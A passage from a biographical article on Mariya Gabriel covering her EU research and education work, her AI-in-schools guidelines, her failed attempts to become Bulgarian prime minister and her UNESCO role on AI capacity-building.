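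Palmowski, who heads the Guild of European Research-Intensive Universities, indicated his larger complaint in his title. He also thought most of the useful tools in the agenda had already been announced. The European University Association's *Welcome improvements in the New European Innovation Agenda* called the original agenda a missed opportunity and preferred the broader view of innovation that the member states endorsed that December. A Commission official conceded that the agenda was not "perfect" and presented it as one of several building blocks.

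The universities' criticism of the agenda was fair, but it applied less to Gabriel's work as a whole. In January 2022 she had presented a separate strategy for universities, and she expanded the European Universities alliances, groups of institutions in different countries that share campuses and run joint degrees. The strategy aimed to increase the number of alliances from 41 to 60 by 2024. The Commission offered €384 million in the 2023 call, the most so far, and more than 500 universities applied to start or strengthen an alliance. The total reached 64 in 2024, after she had left. Long-term funding was still undecided, and Ludovic Thilly of the Coimbra Group of universities considered the alliances the "most vulnerable" of her files, according to Times Higher Education's *EU research and education chief quits for Bulgaria’s top job* (2023).

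### Research and foreign policy

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Gabriel ended the agreements with Russian institutions under Horizon Europe and Euratom, the EU's nuclear research programme. She also gave Ukrainian institutions free access to Horizon Europe, worth around €20 million. The Commission added €25 million for fellowships for displaced researchers and, through the EIC, €20 million for Ukrainian start-ups.

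She had less success with the EU's neighbours. Countries outside the EU can pay to join Horizon Europe as associate members, and the post-Brexit trade agreement of 2020 provided for British membership. The Commission delayed this during its dispute with London over trade rules for Northern Ireland. It also kept Switzerland out after the Swiss government abandoned talks on a broader treaty in 2021. Researchers on both sides wanted the two countries to join. Daniel Spichtinger, a research policy specialist formerly at the Commission, doubted that Gabriel had enough influence to make their case at the highest level. Britain got its deal in September 2023, four months after she left, but the settlement on Northern Ireland that February had mattered far more than the change of commissioner.

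She had more freedom with countries further from Europe. In December 2022 New Zealand became the first country outside Europe's neighbourhood to reach a deal on membership of Horizon Europe, although the deal covers only the part of the programme on global challenges such as health and climate. Canada and South Korea followed. Gabriel led the first negotiations, though the idea of opening the programme to distant countries was not hers.

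### AI in schools

In her new post, Gabriel dealt with AI mostly through education. In September 2020, while the pandemic was disrupting schools, the Commission adopted the Digital Education Action Plan to improve digital teaching and digital skills. The plan included writing guidance on AI for teachers. An expert group worked on the guidance from July 2021 to June 2022, and the Commission published it on 25 October 2022.

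The European Commission's *Ethical guidelines on the use of artificial intelligence (AI) and data* (2022) turned the seven requirements from the 2019 ethics guidelines into questions a school can ask before it buys or uses a system, such as whether a teacher oversees its use, whether pupils can opt out, and whether a chatbot makes clear that it has no feelings. The experts applied the questions to six situations, including software that adapts exercises to each child, a system that suggests diagnoses of learning difficulties, and automatic grading of essays. They also warned that research on the effects of AI in education was still limited.

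Gabriel wrote enthusiastically in her foreword that AI was already changing how schools work and children learn. In the press release, which IEU Monitoring (2022) reproduced, she said that AI could help pupils with learning difficulties and support teachers through more individual instruction, but that it also brought "privacy, security and safety risks, especially when it involves our young people". She thought the guidelines would help keep children safe, but they were only advice. The binding rules were to come from the AI Act, which treats some educational uses, such as scoring exams, as high-risk.

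OpenAI released ChatGPT five weeks later, and teachers soon had to deal with pupils who used software to write their essays. The guidelines' example about essays concerned a school that wanted to use software for grading. In March 2026 the European Commission published a revised edition, *Guidelines on the ethical use of artificial intelligence and data in teaching*, citing the spread of generative AI and the new law. In the foreword, Roxana Mînzatu, the executive vice-president now in charge of education, said that the first edition had "laid important foundations" and was still highly relevant. She was praising her own institution's work, but the new edition does keep the approach of guiding questions and worked examples.

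Outside education, Gabriel wrote about AI mainly as a matter of security. In her 2022 article *Values that make us unique and strong in a multi-lateral geopolitical world*, she listed AI with energy, food and cybersecurity among the fields in which Europe should depend less on unreliable partners. She also wanted more people trained to build AI systems. Besides competition, the war gave her another reason to want European technology.

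### What the research world made of her

Gabriel resigned on 15 May 2023 to try to form a government in Bulgaria. Many academics were sorry to see her go. Kurt Deketelaere, the secretary general of LERU, told Times Higher Education that she was "very dynamic", knew her files well and was open to comments. But he said the Commission's research and education departments were still not closely linked. Bringing those two fields together had been the main argument for her unusual post.

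Research Professional News hoped her successor would be a "similarly safe pair of hands". That description fits the launch of Horizon Europe and her quick response to the pandemic and the war, but it is too kind about the European Innovation Council, which the article barely mentions. The headline of another article in the publication, *Mariya Gabriel leaves a legacy of quiet progress and niggling problems*, is more accurate, though "niggling" understates delays that left companies short of cash for months.

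Spichtinger was harsher. He thought Gabriel's portfolio was too broad for her to concentrate on research, and that her approach lacked the ambition and clarity of that of Moedas, who had a slogan for his policy, "open science, open innovation and open to the world". She mostly developed existing initiatives, such as the alliances and the European Research Area. The innovation agenda was the main exception, and Spichtinger thought it was too early to judge it.

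The comparison is a little unfair to Gabriel, because timing helped Moedas. He also inherited a research programme when he arrived in 2014, but he stayed long enough to propose the next one, which is where a research commissioner can change most. Gabriel left as the Commission was starting to plan the programme that will begin in 2028. Palmowski told Times Higher Education that she would have spent her last year setting its priorities and winning support for its budget, and that the timing of her exit was "probably the worst it could be".

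## What happened when she returned to Bulgaria, and what has she done since?

Gabriel came close to becoming prime minister twice, in May 2023 and in March 2024. Each time, GERB lacked the votes to govern alone, and talks with possible partners broke down. Between the two attempts, she spent ten months as foreign minister in a government that GERB supported together with its main rival.

### The deadlock of May 2023

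Bulgaria held five parliamentary elections between April 2021 and April 2023. GERB came first in the last of them with 69 of the 240 seats, short of the 121 needed for a majority, as Euronews' *European Commissioner Mariya Gabriel tipped to be Bulgaria's next prime minister* reported. The reformist alliance We Continue the Change – Democratic Bulgaria (PP-DB) came second with 64. Together they had a majority, but they were enemies. We Continue the Change had entered politics in 2021 promising to clean up after Borissov's governments. While it was in power in March 2022, police detained Borissov for a day and released him without charge. Three months later, GERB brought that government down with a no-confidence motion.

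Borissov was therefore a poor candidate to lead a coalition with PP-DB. On 10 May 2023 GERB nominated Gabriel, who had worked in Brussels since 2009 and had little part in these quarrels. According to Science Business' *Gabriel called up to end political deadlock in Bulgaria* (2023), Borissov said that GERB's candidate would help Bulgaria get its blocked Covid recovery money, start the process of adopting the euro and begin judicial reform. A day later Gabriel also backed removing Ivan Geshev, the prosecutor general, whom PP-DB had long wanted to replace. The judicial council dismissed him in June.

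Under the Bulgarian constitution, the president first asks the nominee of the largest group in parliament to form a government. This formal request is called a mandate. If that nominee fails within seven days, the mandate goes to the nominee of the second-largest group, and then to the nominee of a group the president chooses. If all three fail, there is a new election.

Von der Leyen gave Gabriel unpaid leave for the negotiations and divided her work between Vestager and Schinas. On 15 May President Rumen Radev handed Gabriel the first mandate, and she resigned from the Commission the same day. She did not yet have a majority, and PP-DB refused to support any government formed on GERB's mandate, so she looked for votes elsewhere. The Movement for Rights and Freedoms, which draws much of its support from Bulgaria's Turkish minority, was willing to back a cabinet of experts. There Is Such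 a People, a populist party with 11 seats, was willing too. That would have given her 116 votes, five too few, and the Socialists would not provide the other five.

The party There Is Such a People then changed its mind, much as it had in June 2022, when it left the previous coalition. Gabriel returned the mandate on 22 May, a week after giving up a job with about a year and a half left in her term.

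### The rotation agreement

The same day, GERB and PP-DB announced that they would govern together after all, using PP-DB's mandate. Nikolai Denkov, a chemist and former education minister from PP-DB, would be prime minister for nine months, with Gabriel as his deputy and foreign minister. They would then swap posts for another nine months. Using PP-DB's mandate let the party keep its promise not to support a government on GERB's. The partners avoided calling the arrangement a coalition, and Bulgarians came to know it as the *sglobka*, or "assemblage".

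The agreement nearly collapsed within a week. Gabriel suspended the talks on 27 May after a recording leaked from a closed PP-DB meeting. She and Denkov stayed in touch unofficially, and she reopened the talks on 31 May after asking for more experts in the cabinet. On 6 June parliament approved the government by 132 votes to 69. Gabriel was the only leading GERB politician in it. PP-DB held the finance and defence ministries, among others, and GERB's MPs had to vote for policies carried out mostly by ministers from outside GERB, an imbalance that mattered a great deal nine months later.

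### Ten months as foreign minister

The government's clearest diplomatic success was Bulgaria's partial entry into the passport-free Schengen area. The Commission had considered Bulgaria technically ready since 2011, but every member state in the zone had to agree, and in December 2022 Austria and the Netherlands voted against admitting it. The Netherlands dropped its objection a year later. Austria, which complained about irregular migration through the Balkans, offered to accept Bulgaria and Romania by air and sea only, in return for tighter border controls. On 30 December 2023 the Council decided to end checks at airports and seaports from 31 March 2024. Checks at the land borders, where lorry drivers had to queue, continued until January 2025.

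Re-Imagine's *Who we are*, a promotional page about a network of experts that includes Gabriel, calls her "instrumental" in this. She did contribute. She knew the subject from her years on Parliament's civil liberties committee, and persuading Austria and the Netherlands was partly a job for diplomats. But much of the credit belongs to others. Interior ministers, not foreign ministers, vote on Schengen, and the Bulgarian interior minister, Kalin Stoyanov, worked out the border measures with his Austrian and Romanian counterparts. Denkov also lobbied other heads of government.

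Gabriel supported military aid to Ukraine, but again the decisions were not hers. In July 2023 parliament approved a gift of about 100 old armoured vehicles that the interior ministry no longer needed. Radev, who opposed sending arms, vetoed the agreement in December, and parliament overrode him within days with the votes of GERB and PP-DB. Gabriel's own work was diplomatic. In September 2023 she met other EU foreign ministers in New York to discuss support for Ukraine. By then, Bulgaria had offered to join three of the ten working groups on President Volodymyr Zelenskyy's peace plan, covering energy, food and the environment, according to BTA's *Bulgarian Deputy PM Gabriel*. Of those three subjects, only food security was a main topic at the peace summit in Switzerland in June 2024.

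In November 2023 her ministry was responsible for deciding whether Sergei Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, could cross Bulgarian airspace on his way to a conference in Skopje, the capital of North Macedonia. It gave permission for his plane but not for his spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, who was under an EU travel ban. Lavrov took a different route.

Gabriel made no breakthrough with North Macedonia, though she had little room to try. In 2022 Bulgaria had lifted its veto on the country's EU membership talks on condition, among others, that North Macedonia add Bulgarians to the peoples named in its constitution. Its government agreed and sent the amendment to parliament in 2023, but the amendment needed a two-thirds majority and the main opposition party refused to support it, wanting any change to take effect only after the country joined the EU. Gabriel held to the 2022 terms, as any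 Bulgarian foreign minister probably would have, because Bulgaria's parliament had approved them and reopening them would have been unpopular. The amendment had not passed when she left office in April 2024, and the opposition won North Macedonia's elections a month later.

### Why the rotation failed

Denkov resigned as agreed on 5 March 2024, and parliament accepted his resignation the next day, exactly nine months after he had taken office. Under the deal, each side was to hold the premiership for nine months, according to the Associated Press report *Bulgaria's prime minister-designate withdraws after talks between political coalitions fail*, published in The Independent. GERB wanted a substantial cabinet reshuffle, while PP-DB wanted only the prime minister and the foreign minister to swap places, according to Eunews (2024).

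Borissov put Gabriel in charge of GERB's negotiating team. The talks were meant to produce a formal governance agreement as well as a list of ministers, so much was still unsettled halfway through the 18 months. On 17 March, GERB demanded "a level playing field" in the government, according to BTA's *Gabriel Won't Run for PM, Clears Way for Early Elections* (2024). Radev gave Gabriel the mandate the next day, with leaders of both alliances present. She said the talks could continue for no more than 24 hours.

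On 19 March she presented a complete cabinet to the president. It included ministers from PP-DB and two GERB MPs in new posts, Hristo Gadzhev at defence and Zhecho Stankov at energy. She said in comments broadcast live that she was acting out of responsibility and that the country needed stability, according to SeeNews' *Bulgaria's GERB-UDF PM-designate Gabriel proposes cabinet*. She would not confirm to reporters that PP-DB had approved the list. Only she had signed the accompanying governance agreement.

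PP-DB announced that nobody had agreed the line-up with it, according to The Sofia Globe's *GERB-UDF’s Maria Gabriel says she will withdraw candidacy to be Prime Minister*, and most of its ministers refused to serve. Assen Vassilev, the acting finance minister and co-leader of We Continue the Change, called Gabriel the new face of the mafia in Bulgaria, and she demanded an apology.

Gabriel defended herself on 20 March by arguing that the ministers had committed in the 2023 deal to serve for 18 months, so she did not need to ask them again. This is a weak argument. If that deal still bound PP-DB's ministers, it is hard to see why GERB was free to replace the ministers of defence and energy. The list was also a gamble, because she could not win the vote in parliament without PP-DB. She may have expected its leaders to give way to avoid another election.

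One more round of talks followed. On Sunday 24 March, Gabriel and her team told reporters that it was "all over". Bulgarian National Radio's *Mariya Gabriel withdraws her candidacy for Prime Minister from Parliament* (2024) reported her account that GERB had made many concessions and received new demands in return, including the removal of Stoyanov, the interior minister. If PP-DB did ask for that, it too had gone beyond a simple exchange of the two top posts. Gabriel sent her withdrawal to parliament on Monday. BTA's *PM-designate Gabriel Withdraws from Government Forming Procedure* quotes her statement, in which she again appealed to "the agreed rotation model".

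PP-DB has the better case about 19 March, because a nominee who announces ministers without their consent can expect them to withdraw. The larger problem was an older disagreement about the rotation. PP-DB had treated it as a change of prime minister, while GERB, which had more MPs but far fewer ministers, saw it as a chance to correct that imbalance. Gabriel had said on television only days earlier that the remaining differences were fairly minor. It is hard to tell how much she was deciding herself, since Borissov still led the party.

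GERB refused to take part in talks on the second or third mandate, and nobody else formed a government. Radev appointed Dimitar Glavchev, the head of the national audit office, as caretaker prime minister. OSW's *Bulgaria* (2024), an analysis from a Polish think tank, pointed out that Glavchev had long been linked with GERB. His cabinet took office on 9 April, and Gabriel lost both her posts. The change to Schengen rules at airports and seaports had come into force nine days earlier. Bulgarians voted again on 9 June, for the sixth time since 2021. When GERB regained the prime minister's office in January 2025, Rosen Zhelyazkov took the job.

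### From party posts to UNESCO

Gabriel returned to European politics, with mixed success. She was a candidate for deputy secretary general of NATO, but the post went to Radmila Šekerinska, a former defence minister of North Macedonia. She also ran unsuccessfully for a vice-presidency of the EPP. In November 2024 she became president of the Robert Schuman Institute, according to the Mo Ibrahim Foundation's biography of her. The institute, in Budapest, is affiliated with the EPP and trains politicians, mainly from central and eastern Europe. In December 2025 she became president of EPP Women, 13 years after it first elected her a vice-president.

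UNESCO announced her appointment as Assistant Director-General for Communication and Information on 30 January 2026, and she succeeded Tawfik Jelassi of Tunisia on 1 March. Her sector works on freedom of expression, the safety of journalists, media development, access to information and digital policy, according to BTA's *Mariya Gabriel to Serve as Assistant Director-General for Communication and Information*. It deals with matters such as how governments should regulate online platforms and how to train officials to use AI. A different sector, social and human sciences, is responsible for UNESCO's best-known text on AI, a recommendation on ethics that its member states adopted in 2021. Gabriel also advises the Director-General, Khaled El-Enany, and represents UNESCO at international meetings.

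The Director-General chooses his assistants, but governments can lobby for their own nationals. Zhelyazkov's GERB-led government nominated Gabriel after it had resigned, and Fakti.bg reported that it strongly supported her. The foreign minister, Georg Georgiev, signed a letter in her favour on 23 January, a week before the announcement. Bulgaria's permanent delegate to UNESCO, Radka Balabanova-Ruleva, also promoted her candidacy, including in talks with El-Enany. Balabanova-Ruleva had been appointed while Gabriel was foreign minister. That connection looks a little close, though a permanent delegate would normally lobby for any candidate the government put forward.

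The Sofia Globe's *Bulgaria’s Maria Gabriel appointed assistant director-general of Unesco* (2026) reports that UNESCO, her new employer, said Gabriel had "spearheaded" the EU's AI strategy and the Digital Europe programme. This is generous, because it leaves out Ansip, who outranked her and presented the strategy. BTA's report credits her with leading "a global initiative" against online disinformation. If that refers to the 2018 code of practice, it is also generous, because the code was a European initiative signed by global companies.

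Money is a constraint in her new job. The United States, which provides about 8% of UNESCO's budget, is due to leave the organisation at the end of December 2026. On 15 July Gabriel signed an agreement under which the Netherlands will give her sector €2.4 million over four years. That is useful for individual projects but averages only €600,000 a year.

### What she has said about AI since 2023

Her fullest public comments on AI in these years came in September 2023, when she was in New York for the UN General Assembly. She had just discussed the subject with US Secretary of State Antony Blinken, the British and Singaporean foreign ministers, and officials from Kenya, Spain and the OECD. She told reporters that AI could help countries reach the UN's development goals, for example in medicine, agriculture and energy. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had warned that day that the world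 was far behind on those goals.

The risks she named included threats to human rights and privacy. She thought people would trust AI only if working with it protected their privacy and rights and did not eliminate their jobs. BTA's report does not mention how she thought governments could meet the last condition, which is very demanding. She was more specific about Bulgaria, which she wanted to promote as a regional centre of innovation by attracting talent and investment. This had some basis, since Sofia had the supercomputer from her time as digital commissioner and a new AI research institute, INSAIT, which had opened in 2022 with help from two Swiss universities.

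At UNESCO she has concentrated on what governments can do with AI. In June 2026 she and Cosmas Zavazava, development director of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecoms agency, invited governments, companies and universities to the launch of a joint training programme for public servants. *Invitation to the official launch of the ITU-UNESCO Joint Capacity Development Programme* (Zavazava and Gabriel, 2026) argues that gaps in infrastructure, skills and policy keep many countries from benefiting from AI. The two agencies plan to train officials, improve an online learning system and support a network of public administration schools.

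The launch took place on 7 July at AI for Good, the ITU's annual summit in Geneva. Zavazava began his speech, published by ITU (2026), by greeting Gabriel, and went on to make the case for the programme in more detail. He said that most civil servants had no training for AI, yet they have to regulate, buy and supervise it. He warned that without the necessary knowledge, governments risk biased welfare systems and criminal justice decisions that nobody can explain. He hoped for a shared curriculum covering subjects such as procurement and assessing human rights risks, courses for trainers, exchanges between countries, and workshops on real policy problems. He asked governments to make the training compulsory. He did not say how many officials it would reach, and he was still looking for partners and funding.

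The programme fits Gabriel's earlier work on digital skills, but many of the countries UNESCO serves are much further behind in AI than the EU. Their governments will mostly buy systems built abroad.

She has also given UNESCO's support to regional meetings. In early June 2026 she received Mohamed Ben Amor, the head of AICTO, an Arab organisation for information technology, in Paris to discuss an AI summit planned for September in Hammamet, Tunisia. According to AICTO (2026), she said the summit was in keeping with global efforts to build strong frameworks for AI governance and ethics. This standard diplomatic language gives little idea of which rules she would favour.
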